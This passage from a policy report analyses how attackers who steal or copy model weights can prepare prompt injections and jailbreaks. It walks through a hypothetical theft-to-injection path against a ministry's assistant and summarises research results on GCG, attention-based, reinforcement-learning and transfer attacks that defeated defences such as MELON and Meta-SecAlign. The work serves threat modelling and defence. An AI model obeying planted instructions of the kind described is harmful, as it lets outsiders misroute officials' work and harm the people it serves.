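
### Routes into full access

ATLAS has no single technique for stealing weights. Adversaries reach full access, or something close to it, through techniques that belong to other tactics.

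In the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (T0002.001), an adversary downloads the victim's model or a similar one. MITRE notes that organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on their own data, so the public version may be only the starting point for the deployed model. If the public material includes parts of the deployed model, the adversary can craft attacks on that model directly.

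Two ATLAS techniques cover theft. AI Artifact Collection (T0035) is gathering models, datasets and the records that a model produces in use, and Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) is getting them out of the victim's network by conventional hacking. The exfiltration entry is two sentences long and refers readers to ATT&CK for the rest. Its only platform tag is "Enterprise", which MITRE uses for techniques against ordinary IT. A ministry that filtered ATLAS for generative AI would therefore see the entry on full model access but miss the one on the theft that leads to it.

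ATLAS has two entries for training an imitation of a model on its answers to queries, Extract AI Model (T0024.002) and Train Proxy via Replication (T0005.001). They describe the procedure in almost the same words, but MITRE connects extraction with stealing intellectual property and replication with preparing an attack. Neither gives the adversary the victim's own weights, so ATLAS classifies an attack developed on the imitation as a black-box transfer, even though the adversary has full access to the imitation.

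### The ministry's assistant, from theft to impact

Suppose the foreign service wants the ministry to overlook a formal notice that requires a reply within 30 days. The table shows one possible path through ATLAS. The ratings come from MITRE, and the last column is a judgement about this invented case.

| Step | What the service does | Technique and tactic | Rating | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
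| 1 | Learns from the ministry's website which model the assistant uses | Search Victim-Owned Websites (T0003), Reconnaissance | Demonstrated | Practically nobody |
| 2 | Logs in to the developer's network with an employee's password | Valid Accounts (T0012), Initial Access | Realized | The developer |
| 3 | Finds where the developer keeps its models | Discover AI Artifacts (T0007), Discovery | Demonstrated | The developer |
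| 4 | Gathers the weights and architecture files | AI Artifact Collection (T0035), Collection | Realized | The developer |
| 5 | Copies the files out | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025), Exfiltration | Realized | The developer |
| 6 | Now has full access to the base model | Full AI Model Access (T0044), AI Model Access | Demonstrated | Nobody |
| 7 | Fine-tunes its copy on invented letters | Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (T0005.000), AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Nobody |
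| 8 | Writes hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065), Resource Development | Realized | Nobody |
| 9 | Tests thousands of letters on its copy | Verify Attack (T0042), AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Nobody |
| 10 | Sends the ministry the notice, with the best instruction hidden in it | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093), Initial Access | Demonstrated | The ministry |
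| 11 | Relies on the assistant to obey the instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001), Execution | Demonstrated | The ministry, if it checks the output |
| 12 | Waits while the notice sits in the wrong department and the deadline passes | External Harms (T0048), Impact | Realized | The ministry, too late |

The stolen weights give the service full access to the developer's model in step 6. In step 7 the service uses them as a proxy for the ministry's model, which has had further training. If the service also stole the fine-tuned weights, step 7 would be unnecessary and T0044 would apply to the ministry's own model.

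The path also has two victims. The developer could catch the service in steps 2 to 5, but the ministry could do so only from step 10. If ministry officials built a threat model from events they could detect themselves, they would list an odd letter, a wrong decision and a missed deadline. They would leave out T0044, although it explains why the letter was so well prepared.

### What "Demonstrated" means

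MITRE gives each technique one of three maturity ratings. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that it can work, "Demonstrated" means somebody has carried it out in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an adversary has used it in a real attack. T0044 and White-Box Optimization are rated "Demonstrated", and collection, exfiltration and query access are rated "Realized".

The ratings are too rough for a planner to conclude that real adversaries take AI files but do not go on to use full access. Collection and exfiltration cover datasets, telemetry and other information as well as models, so their rating is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights. Microsoft's testers stole a model file and then used White-Box Optimization, but MITRE's record of the exercise has no step for full model access (T0044). How often full access appears in ATLAS therefore depends partly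 on how MITRE's editors code each case.

The ratings can also be out of date. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (T0052.001) as "Feasible", although its description of the technique refers to reports that the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a fake video of its finance chief.

An attacker's full access to a model is especially likely to go unrecorded. A victim who finds a forged letter can report it, but cannot tell whether the sender first tested it on a stolen model. The missing "Realized" label is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Since it doesn't show that they are common either, an agency with little money can reasonably deal first with techniques that adversaries are known to have used, such as prompt injection.

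### Mitigations before and after the loss

MITRE links T0044 to Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005), which restricts who can reach model registries, production models and training data. In another mitigation, AI Model Distribution Methods (M0017), MITRE advises organisations to consider serving models from the cloud, because placing them on edge devices gives adversaries more access. Both mitigations aim to prevent full access and do nothing about an adversary who already has it.

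ATLAS labels mitigations by the stage of a system's life and by whether they are policy or technical measures, but these labels don't show whether a measure still works once an attacker has the weights. The next table sorts some of the mitigations relevant to the steps around T0044.

| Mitigation | Before the adversary has the weights | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) | Makes theft harder | No help against that copy |
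| AI Model Distribution Methods (M0017) | Keeps model files off devices that people can steal | No help against that copy |
| Encrypt Sensitive Information (M0012) | Makes a copied file useless without the key | No help once the adversary has a decrypted copy |
| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (M0004) | Slows extraction and black-box attacks | Little help, since the adversary can test offline |
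| Predictive AI Model Hardening (M0003) | Makes evasion harder | Still makes evasion harder, even with white-box optimisation |
| Predictive AI Input Restoration (M0010) | Cleans altered inputs before the model sees them | Helps most if the adversary does not know the method |
| Generative AI Guardrails (M0020) | Screen prompts, documents and outputs | Still help, especially if the adversary cannot test against them |
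| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029) | Lets a person stop a bad action | Works as well as before |

MITRE warns that query controls may not protect against attacks on an offline model. Reducing the detail in a model's outputs has the same weakness. It makes attacks harder to verify through an interface, but a person with a copy of the model can see every output in full. MITRE also asks organisations to test input restoration against adaptive attacks.

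For a closed model, the developer controls most of the measures that prevent theft, and the ministry controls most of those that still work afterwards. For example, the ministry could use conventional software to send every letter that carries a legal deadline to a clerk, whatever the assistant decides. The letter would then reach a person even if the service had perfected its hidden instruction on the stolen model.

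MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes initial work on tools for rehearsing attacks of this kind. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and the supporting code lets testers choose which model to run. The ministry could use similar tools to practise steps 10 and 11, though a tester who only sends prompts would learn little about what an attacker who has the model's weights can achieve.

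MITRE's D3FEND connects attacks to defences through digital artifacts, the files, processes and network traffic that an attack touches and a defender can protect or watch. As of 26 August 2026, *Full AI Model Access*, the D3FEND page for T0044, listed no artifacts and invited readers to contribute some. The word "yet" in the notice suggests the work is unfinished. Until someone adds artifacts, an official who looks up T0044 there will find a definition but no countermeasures. Ordinary file protections would still apply to a file of weights.

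### An assumption and an event

In NIST's taxonomy, a tester assumes what the attacker knows before starting, whereas in ATLAS the attacker gains full access during the attack. NIST's approach is useful for studying what an attacker could do with the weights, and ATLAS for studying how they would get them and whether anyone would notice.

NIST mostly leaves model theft to other taxonomies, while a reader of ATLAS can easily overlook knowledge that the adversary had before attacking the agency. If an agency deploys an open-weight model, the adversary can download the same file from the same website, so no break-in occurs. If the model was stolen from its developer two years earlier, the agency's logs won't show it. An official who searches those logs for signs of T0044 could reasonably but wrongly rule it out.

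MITRE narrowed this gap in July 2026 with a new mitigation, AI Red Team (M0035). In it, MITRE asks testers to write a threat model that defines the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints, which is very close to NIST's scheme, but does not suggest what level of knowledge to assume. MITRE also tells testers to rank attacks by likelihood and severity. A team that took likelihood from the maturity ratings would probably rank full access below techniques already rated "Realized".

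ATLAS has no technique for gray-box access. MITRE uses the term in M0017, which recommends computing features in the cloud so that adversaries cannot study how a system prepares its inputs. It also uses it in its record of an exercise in which the security company Kaspersky evaded its own malware detector knowing only the features it used. Otherwise, ATLAS divides partial knowledge into separate discoveries: the model's family (T0014), its categories (T0013), outputs that users should not see (T0063) and the system prompt (T0069.002). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several more for agents, including the tools they can call and the events that trigger them.

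Such a list is more exact than the word "gray-box" because it names each thing the adversary has learned. But a path through ATLAS contains only the steps that somebody took. It has no entry for the foreign service's lack of the system prompt, which determines much of what the service can do. T0044 also doesn't specify which model the adversary can access, so the ministry would have to add that the service has the base model but not the fine-tuned one. A tester's brief for the assistant could combine the two schemes by assuming T0044 for the base model and nothing under T0069.002, and starting the exercise at step 7.

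## Experiments comparing attackers who know more and less

An attacker with a model's weights can compute things that other attackers have to guess or measure. The size of this advantage depends on how well the others can guess, as a calculation on a very small model illustrates.

### A classifier to work out by hand

Suppose an agency screens benefit claims with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

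score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.3

The agency sends any claim that scores above zero to an investigator. One claim has the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so it scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. The claimant wants to avoid the investigator and can change each value by up to 0.1 without contradicting the supporting documents.

A claimant who has stolen the weights (2, −1, 0.5) lowers the first and third input values by 0.1 each and raises the second by 0.1. The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, from 0.30 to −0.05, and the claim gets through.

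Now suppose the claimant has only a surrogate, a model built to imitate the agency's, with weights (2, 1, 0.5). The claimant therefore lowers all three values. Lowering the second one raises the real score, so the total drop is only 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The claim still scores 0.15 and goes to the investigator.

A claimant who can submit test claims and see their exact scores can learn as much as the thief from four queries. A claim of all zeros returns the constant, −0.3. The claim (1, 0, 0) returns 1.7, so the first weight is 2, and two more queries give the other weights.

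If the limit on changes were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the thief could lower the score by only 0.175 and would also fail. To succeed, the thief needs a limit above 0.3 / 3.5 ≈ 0.086, and the claimant with the surrogate needs one above 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2.

A surrogate can be quite inaccurate and still work, because the attacker needs only the sign of each weight to know which way to move a value. A surrogate with weights of (5, −0.1, 3) would have worked as well as the real model. By the same logic, fine-tuning must change the directions in which a model is vulnerable to protect it from an attacker who has the base version.

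If the agency reveals only whether a claim went to an investigator, the claimant can still try every combination of changes. Three values that can each go up or down by 0.1 give 2³ = 8 combinations, and only one of them works. A small colour image has 150,528 values, which give far too many combinations to try, so attackers need better ways to search.

### Gradient, query and transfer attacks

In a linear classifier the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, and it is the same for every input. In a neural network it changes from one input to the next, so one large step, as in the Fast Gradient Sign Method, can go wrong partway. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *TabAttackBench*. In the notation used earlier, one step is:

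xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(xᵢ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack starts from a random point within that limit, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

He et al. tested attacks on tables of records, such as loan application data. They used only white-box methods, arguing that these give an upper bound on a model's vulnerability. That is true only if the attacker makes the best possible use of the weights, and attackers on language models often do not.

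Query attacks estimate the gradient from the model's scores, if it returns them. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong and move it, by trial and error, along the boundary between two labels towards the input they want to use. NIST says query attacks typically take fewer than 1,000 queries. An agency could miss that many in ordinary traffic, but it could also block the attack with a fairly loose limit per account. The figure is for classifiers, and attacks on language models can take far more queries.

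An attacker needs a surrogate model for a transfer attack. Some attackers train one on the target's answers. Others never contact the target and optimise against several models at once, hoping that an input that fools all of them will also fool the target. NIST cites work by Demontis and others, who found that transfer depends on the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Researchers have also trained a shadow model and used it to get past Proofpoint's commercial email protection.

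The standard gradient attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and others published in 2023. The attacker adds a short string of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads, to a request. At each step the attacker uses the gradient to pick possible replacement tokens, runs the model on a batch of candidate strings, and keeps the best one. Zou and others optimised strings on open models and showed that some of them also worked on closed commercial models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 runs of the model, to find a string of 20 tokens.

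### What the target's own weights add

Some defences against prompt injection fine-tune a model to ignore any instructions in the data it processes. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign are openly available examples, and Meta has released Llama models with Meta-SecAlign built in. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) attacked one of these models, Meta-SecAlign-8B, from two positions.

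Yang and colleagues began with a related model, an earlier Llama that they had defended with SecAlign themselves. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and the versions from early in the process are almost as easy to attack as the undefended model. They found a string that worked on an early version, used it as the starting point for attacking the next, and continued until they had one that worked on the finished model. The string made the model obey a harmless planted instruction to answer with a fixed word, whatever the user had asked for.

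An attacker who could only send this string to Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 63.9% of the time. An attacker who also had the target's weights and used them to refine the string for five more steps succeeded 78.3% of the time on 198 new prompts. The 95% confidence intervals, 57.2–70.2% and 72.0–83.4%, do not overlap, so the gain of about 14 points is probably real.

The choice of method and surrogate mattered much more. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary GCG on the same related model, the resulting string never worked on the target, even after 5,000 further steps on the target's own weights. Strings from surrogates in other model families, Mistral and Qwen, also scored zero. In this experiment, an attacker who had a good related model but not the target's weights did far better than one who had the weights but used ordinary GCG.

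Attackers can also gain from knowing the defence. MELON, a defence for AI agents, runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise. If both runs trigger the same action, it attributes the action to an instruction hidden in the data. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with a program that uses a language model to propose injections and revise them based on earlier results. The program succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. It succeeded 95% of the time with the MELON paper and implementation details, because it learned to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs.

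Attackers gained these 19 points by knowing the design of a defence rather than the weights of a model. The gain is not directly comparable with the 14 points in the other experiment, because the targets and tasks differ. It still suggests that a ministry should think about who knows its input filter as well as who has its model. But keeping the filter secret would be weak protection, since an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded three times out of four.

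MELON was one of 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most. For example, the developers of Meta-SecAlign reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, and the search program reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and set no tight limit on computing power. They used gradients against only one of the 12.

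### Queries and people against gradients

The exception was RPO, a defence that adds an optimised system prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests. The gradient attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. A reinforcement learning attack, in which a second language model writes attempts and learns from the score each one receives, succeeded 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

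The reinforcement learning attack used the target model's answers and, as part of its score, the probability the model assigned to the words the attacker wanted. It did not use the model's weights, but some commercial interfaces hide the probabilities it relied on.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) suggest in *May I have your Attention?* why gradients help so little. They compared standard GCG with a version that picked candidate tokens at random, using the same number of steps and candidates. Across 50 prompts, with up to five random starting points each, the average difference was close to zero. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the prediction is often poor.

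The weights were still useful, because in both versions Pandya and colleagues ran the model on every candidate and read off the exact probability of the answer they wanted. Someone with a copy of the model can do this 256,000 times without asking anyone's permission. A customer of a hosted model would have to pay for the queries, might not see the probabilities and might lose the account.

Pandya and colleagues also designed an attack that makes better use of the model's internals. It first looks for tokens that make the model concentrate its attention on the planted instruction, then optimises the answer. Attention is the numerical weight the model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one, and an outsider cannot see these weights. The table gives success rates on 40 prompts against models defended with SecAlign.

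| Defended model | Tokens the attacker may add | GCG | Attention-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |

Both attackers have the weights, so the gap between the last two columns measures skill in using them. The attackers also know the model's entire input, including the user's request, an assumption that Pandya and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

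Other researchers have matched or beaten such rates with queries alone. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a small language model to write injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B using only the target's responses. The usual training method failed because nearly every early attempt was unsuccessful, which left the attacking model almost nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues fixed this by rewarding variety and giving rare successes extra weight. After training on 100 examples, the attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 sets of tasks, and on practically every task within ten attempts. Fixed templates succeeded 4–7% of the time.

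Yang and colleagues attacked the same model, Meta-SecAlign-8B, using its weights, and succeeded 78.3% of the time. The comparison shows that attackers can defeat the model without its weights, but the prompts differ, so we can't conclude that queries work better than weights.

Query attacks on closed models have had more uneven results. Against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Yin and colleagues succeeded on 95% of single attempts in a test where the agent makes one decision. On AgentDojo, where the agent must pick the right tool and fill in details such as a recipient's address, the rate was 24%, rising to 52% when they trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks. *Learning to Inject* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning for prompt injection, reports a 50.37% success rate for its trained attacker against the older GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3.16% for simply planting the instruction.

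Human attackers also did well in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, which had 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. The comparison favored the participants, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of them beat it. They could also see the agent's reasoning and actions, and found out immediately whether they had succeeded.

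Nearly all these attackers had some kind of feedback from the target. That is realistic for a public chat assistant, and stealing its weights may add little to an attacker's success rate. The ministry's assistant gives outsiders no feedback, so the foreign service cannot run a query attack on it, however good the method, unless the service has something else to practise on.

### A stolen base model against a secret fine-tune

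Researchers studied this problem in image models first. *Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of AI models in Android apps, reviews earlier work in which attackers could mislead a private model if they knew the public pre-trained model it was built from. Those attacks worked only if the developer had left the pre-trained part unchanged and trained a new final stage on top, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning the whole model would prevent them.

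Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight open chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on each of five tasks covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. The attacker had full access to the base model and knew that the target was fine-tuned from it, but never queried the target. The attacker then tried to jailbreak the target using 100 harmful requests.

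To measure how much the missing fine-tuned weights would have helped the attacker, Tan and colleagues also ran two of the attacks with those weights. The table shows averages over the eight base models, calculated from their results.

| Attack | With the fine-tuned weights | With only the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.8% | 21.9% |
| AutoDAN, which mutates prompts and keeps the best | 60.3% | 37.3% |
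| PGP, designed by Tan and colleagues | Not in the comparison | 75.9% |

Having only the base model, rather than the fine-tuned weights, cut an attacker's success rate by more than half with GCG and by more than a third with AutoDAN. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore helped against each method, but the choice of target model mattered even more. With full weights, AutoDAN succeeded 7% of the time on the fine-tuned versions of one Llama model and 100% of the time on those of a DeepSeek model.

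PGP more than makes up the loss. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the base model on unrelated tasks, records which jailbreaks still work on them, and trains a simple classifier to predict from the base model's internal activity whether a jailbreak will survive fine-tuning. For one Llama model, the classifier was right at least about 75% of the time when it used the deeper layers. The attacker then searches for prompts that jailbreak the base model and look likely to survive. Tan and colleagues held out the fine-tuned target model each time, so PGP never had access to it.

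This is close to what the foreign service would do when it fine-tunes its stolen model on invented letters, but Tan and colleagues studied jailbreaks, while the ministry has to worry about planted instructions. The success rate of PGP with the fine-tuned weights is also missing, so it is unclear how much the service would gain by stealing those too.

The attacker may not need the right base model either. Tan and colleagues used PGP on one base model and tried the resulting prompts on fine-tuned versions of the others. Many of these mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%, although the right base model usually did better. Some of the danger to the ministry would therefore remain even without the theft, because the service could practise on an open model.

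A mismatch between the attacker's models and the target weakens older transfer methods more. Tan and colleagues retested the approach of Zou and others, optimising on two models at once, and its average success rate was 13.1%. One of the two models was the base of a group of targets, and the attack's 40.2% success rate on that group raised the average. Over the other seven groups, the average was 9.2%.

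An attacker who has stolen the fine-tuned weights can attack more effectively if the base model is public. Yang and colleagues mixed the weights of an undefended Llama model with those of its SecAlign version in 51 different proportions, and used the mixtures in place of the intermediate versions that only a developer would have. Their attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts (confidence interval 70–97%). Ordinary GCG on the defended model alone had succeeded on 6% of a different set of 50 prompts. The foreign service cannot mix weights this way because it lacks the ministry's version. It could, however, apply a published defence to its stolen model, save every intermediate version, and hope that the resulting attack string transfers to the ministry's model.

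Defenders can prepare for an attacker who has the base model. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of speech recognition, proposes generating attacks on the public base model and including them when fine-tuning the private model. In its experiments, this protected the private model against such attacks much better than standard adversarial training did. The approach depends on defenders guessing correctly what the attacker has.

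Tan and colleagues propose a defence in which the defender rearranges and rescales the base model's weights according to a private key before fine-tuning, without changing the model's answers. Fine-tuning then starts from different weights and produces a model that shares fewer weaknesses with the public one. In tests on four of the base models, the defence reduced PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. Existing defences, such as safety reminders in the prompt, had much smaller effects. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected weights might be able to work out an approximate key.

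Both defences require access to the base model's weights during fine-tuning. The ministry lacks this access because its supplier built the assistant on a closed model. The ministry would have to ask the supplier or the developer to apply the defences.

### Rehearsal that the defender cannot see

A success rate doesn't count the attempts made before the final one, which an attacker with a copy of the model can make in private. If a hosted model allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 256 days for the 256,000 model runs in a standard GCG attack. The limit would not apply to an attacker who has the weights.

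The two gains can be compared with a formula that Yang and colleagues apply to repeated attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a success rate of 63.9%, the figure for a related model, an attacker needs three letters for a 95% chance of at least one success. With the target's own weights, the rate is 78.3% and two letters are enough. Having the target's weights therefore reduces the number of letters needed by one, while having a model to practice on avoids all the failed attempts that the defender could otherwise have seen.

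The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success if the attempts are not independent. If a filter unknown to the service blocks one letter, it will probably block similar ones. The service also cannot see whether a letter worked, so it has to decide in advance how many to send, and each extra letter gives a clerk another chance to notice something odd.

Practice on a copy helps attackers most against systems like the ministry's, which accept documents from the public and show nothing in return. Tan and colleagues assumed the attacker would get no feedback from the target, and most of their PGP prompts worked on the first attempt. The advantage is smaller against a public chatbot, because an attacker can practise on the chatbot itself, possibly through many accounts, though its owner can look for these attempts in the logs.

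### From laboratory models to government systems

None of these experiments attacked an AI system in government use. The targets with stolen or published weights were mostly open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none of the closed targets was among the strongest models of late 2026. The results for Llama and Mistral may not carry over to much larger models, and no one can tell from them which way the error would go.

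The tasks were simple, too. An attack that makes a model answer with one fixed word is easier to score than one that makes an assistant send a legal notice to the wrong department. The fall from 95% to 24% for GPT-5-nano, when the task changed from a single decision to a realistic series of actions, suggests how much this can matter. Automatic scoring also introduces errors. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacking model learn to score highly by repeating a string many times without meaningfully defeating the defence, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

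Testing with a fixed attack budget makes a system look safer than it is. When Pandya and colleagues let GCG add 35 tokens instead of 20, its success rate against the defended Llama model rose from 12.5% to 45%. A letter to a ministry has room for thousands of tokens. An agency that reads "0% against white-box attacks" in a supplier's report should ask how many steps and tokens the testers used and whether they tried anything besides GCG.

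Finally, most of these researchers attacked a model or a single defence, while the ministry's assistant also has a sorting prompt, a filter and clerks who may catch a misplaced letter. To measure the effect of attacker knowledge directly, the ministry would need two teams of testers, one with only the base model and one that also has the fine-tuned weights, the prompt and the filter. Each team would send a fixed number of letters to a test version of the assistant, and the ministry would compare how many got through and how many the clerks caught.

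## What government guidance tells deployers to assume

A ministry is more likely to run such a test if official guidance tells it to. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that they meant their taxonomy to inform "other standards and future practice guides", so official texts on AI security are a reasonable place to look for attackers who already have the model. Three questions are worth asking about each text:

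- Do its writers use NIST's white-box, gray-box and black-box levels, or send readers to ATLAS?
- Do they tell a deployer which level of knowledge to assume?
- Do they plan only to keep the weights from being stolen, or also for the time after a theft?

Almost all of this guidance is voluntary, and some is still in draft. It shows what governments advise, which may be quite different from what agencies do.

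In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that deployers limit the information they release about their systems and design applications on the assumption that the model may produce malicious output. Limiting information slows an attacker who is still learning about the model but does very little to stop one who has the weights. Designing for malicious output, for example by sending every letter with a legal deadline to a clerk, helps against both. A ministry could follow both suggestions without deciding what its attackers know.

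### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk, lists 106 outcomes, called subcategories, such as having tested backups. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations for AI to these outcomes. For each outcome, it also proposes separate priorities, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Most of the writers work at MITRE, so one might expect the profile to use both the NIST and MITRE ATLAS threat models.

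Megas and colleagues cite both the NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, but only briefly. They list example references under many outcomes, often citing the taxonomy by its number, AI 100-2e2025, without a section or page. An official who follows the reference has to search a long technical report for the definitions of attacker knowledge. For ATLAS, they usually give the number of a mitigation, such as M0005 on controlling access to models. Some of these mitigations only loosely match the outcomes they are listed under. For example, M0017, which recommends serving models from the cloud, appears beside an outcome about having enough computing capacity.

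Risk assessment is the natural place to specify what an attacker knows. The framework asks organisations to identify threats and estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Megas and colleagues give both tasks top priority. The dangers they name include adversarial input, data leakage, data poisoning and agents manipulated into running code. These are kinds of attack or failure, so the ministry could copy the whole list into its risk register without deciding whether the person sending the adversarial input has a copy of the model.

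The omission matters because the likelihood depends on it. Let q be the chance that the adversary has a good enough model to practise on, s₁ the success rate with that practice and s₀ the rate without it. The overall chance of success is:

P = q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀

In the experiments on Meta-SecAlign-8B, fixed templates succeeded about 5% of the time, and a string built on a related model succeeded about 64% of the time. With q = 0.1, P is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 11%, so a one-in-ten chance that the adversary can practise more than doubles the estimate. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different sets of prompts. The ministry also cannot supply a value for q, which depends partly on how well the developer guards its network.

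Megas and colleagues say that a model should generally be protected as carefully as its training data and any data it can reach in use. This rule is sensible for privacy, because a model can leak that data, but it does not fully address weight theft. If an agency trained a benefits classifier entirely on anonymous published records, the rule would give the weights little protection, although a claimant who had them could work out exactly how to stay below the threshold for investigation.

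Their recovery advice suits a model that somebody has tampered with. After an incident, the organisation should reduce what the model can access, find the problem in the logs and restore a stable backup. If a thief has copied the model, the backup is identical to the stolen copy, so restoring it changes nothing. In discussing resilience, Megas and colleagues warn that earlier versions of a model may share a newly discovered weakness and that creating and deploying a resistant one may be "non-trivial". Their warning is about discovered flaws, but a deployer whose model has leaked is in much the same position.

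Some of the other advice would still work after a theft of the model's weights. Megas and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, and limiting, isolating or forbidding code execution. An agency that did all this might be fairly well protected against an attacker who has the weights, even if it hadn't planned for one.

The ministry would be less likely to find out how well protected it was. Megas and colleagues recommend red-team exercises and joint testing with model suppliers, but for securing AI systems they add only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. They rate the outcome as foundational, which they say does not mean low priority. A team following standard practice could reasonably test the ministry's assistant by mailing it letters, without a copy of any model.

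The Profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and ran three more working sessions in April and May. In November 2026 NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", so there is time to add a sentence about attacker knowledge. People who attended earlier sessions might welcome it. Slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list "lack of common taxonomy" and a strong need for risk assessment guidance among the themes of sessions held five or six months after the taxonomy came out.

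### Overlays for federal security controls

US federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of an overlay for agencies that use and fine-tune predictive AI.

NIST's overlay uses the taxonomy much more systematically than the Profile does. It maps the taxonomy's attacks to controls in the catalogue, and each worked example ends with the identifiers of the relevant attacks. Of these identifiers, only the one for black-box evasion indicates what the attacker knows, and none of the 11 worked examples uses it. The overlay therefore keeps the taxonomy's list of attacks but omits its levels of attacker knowledge.

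One of the examples is a control on threat modelling, in which NIST asks developers to keep updating their understanding of the threats from development to deployment. NIST assumes that the method is the same whether an agency or an outside vendor built the system. The control does not describe an attacker as a starting point, so a vendor could satisfy it with a threat model that assumes a black-box attacker.

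NIST acknowledges most clearly that knowledge helps attackers in a control called Prevent Exfiltration. There, NIST explains that leaked information about a model can lead to "more sophisticated attacks", and quotes the taxonomy's remark about data extraction that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The standard controls for a system of moderate importance do not include this one, so the overlay would add it.

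NIST mainly has in mind information that escapes through the use of an application. It suggests that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent it. This seems doubtful for weights, because someone who copies the final weights from a training cluster the day before release has the same file the agency will run a day later.

One of the outline's two use cases resembles the ministry's assistant. In it, an agency uses predictive AI to screen résumés sent in by the public. NIST's monitoring controls look for uncontrolled queries and for attempts to extract information about the model. An applicant who already has a copy of the model needs neither and can send one carefully prepared résumé. Several of the other controls that NIST says the overlay may include would help more, among them output filtering, penetration testing and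 procedures for failing safely. The developers could mark which controls still work when the attacker has the model.

NIST planned to publish the first volumes as public drafts by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only the original concept paper and the January outline. The ministry's assistant would fall mainly under the generative AI overlay, which comes later in the series.

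### What the security agencies recommend

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is the American text written most directly for a body like the ministry. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. The agencies cite ATLAS and advise deployers to require a threat model from the primary developer and use it to guide their defence planning.

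It makes sense to ask the developer, which knows the system best. But the developer may regard the theft of its weights mainly as the loss of a valuable asset, so the ministry has to ask specifically what the thief could then do to the ministry.

The agencies recommend protecting model weights by hardening the interfaces used to access them, isolating their storage and using hardware protection where feasible. A deployer who runs the model on its own servers can do all of this. The ministry probably has no weights file to isolate because its supplier built on a closed model.

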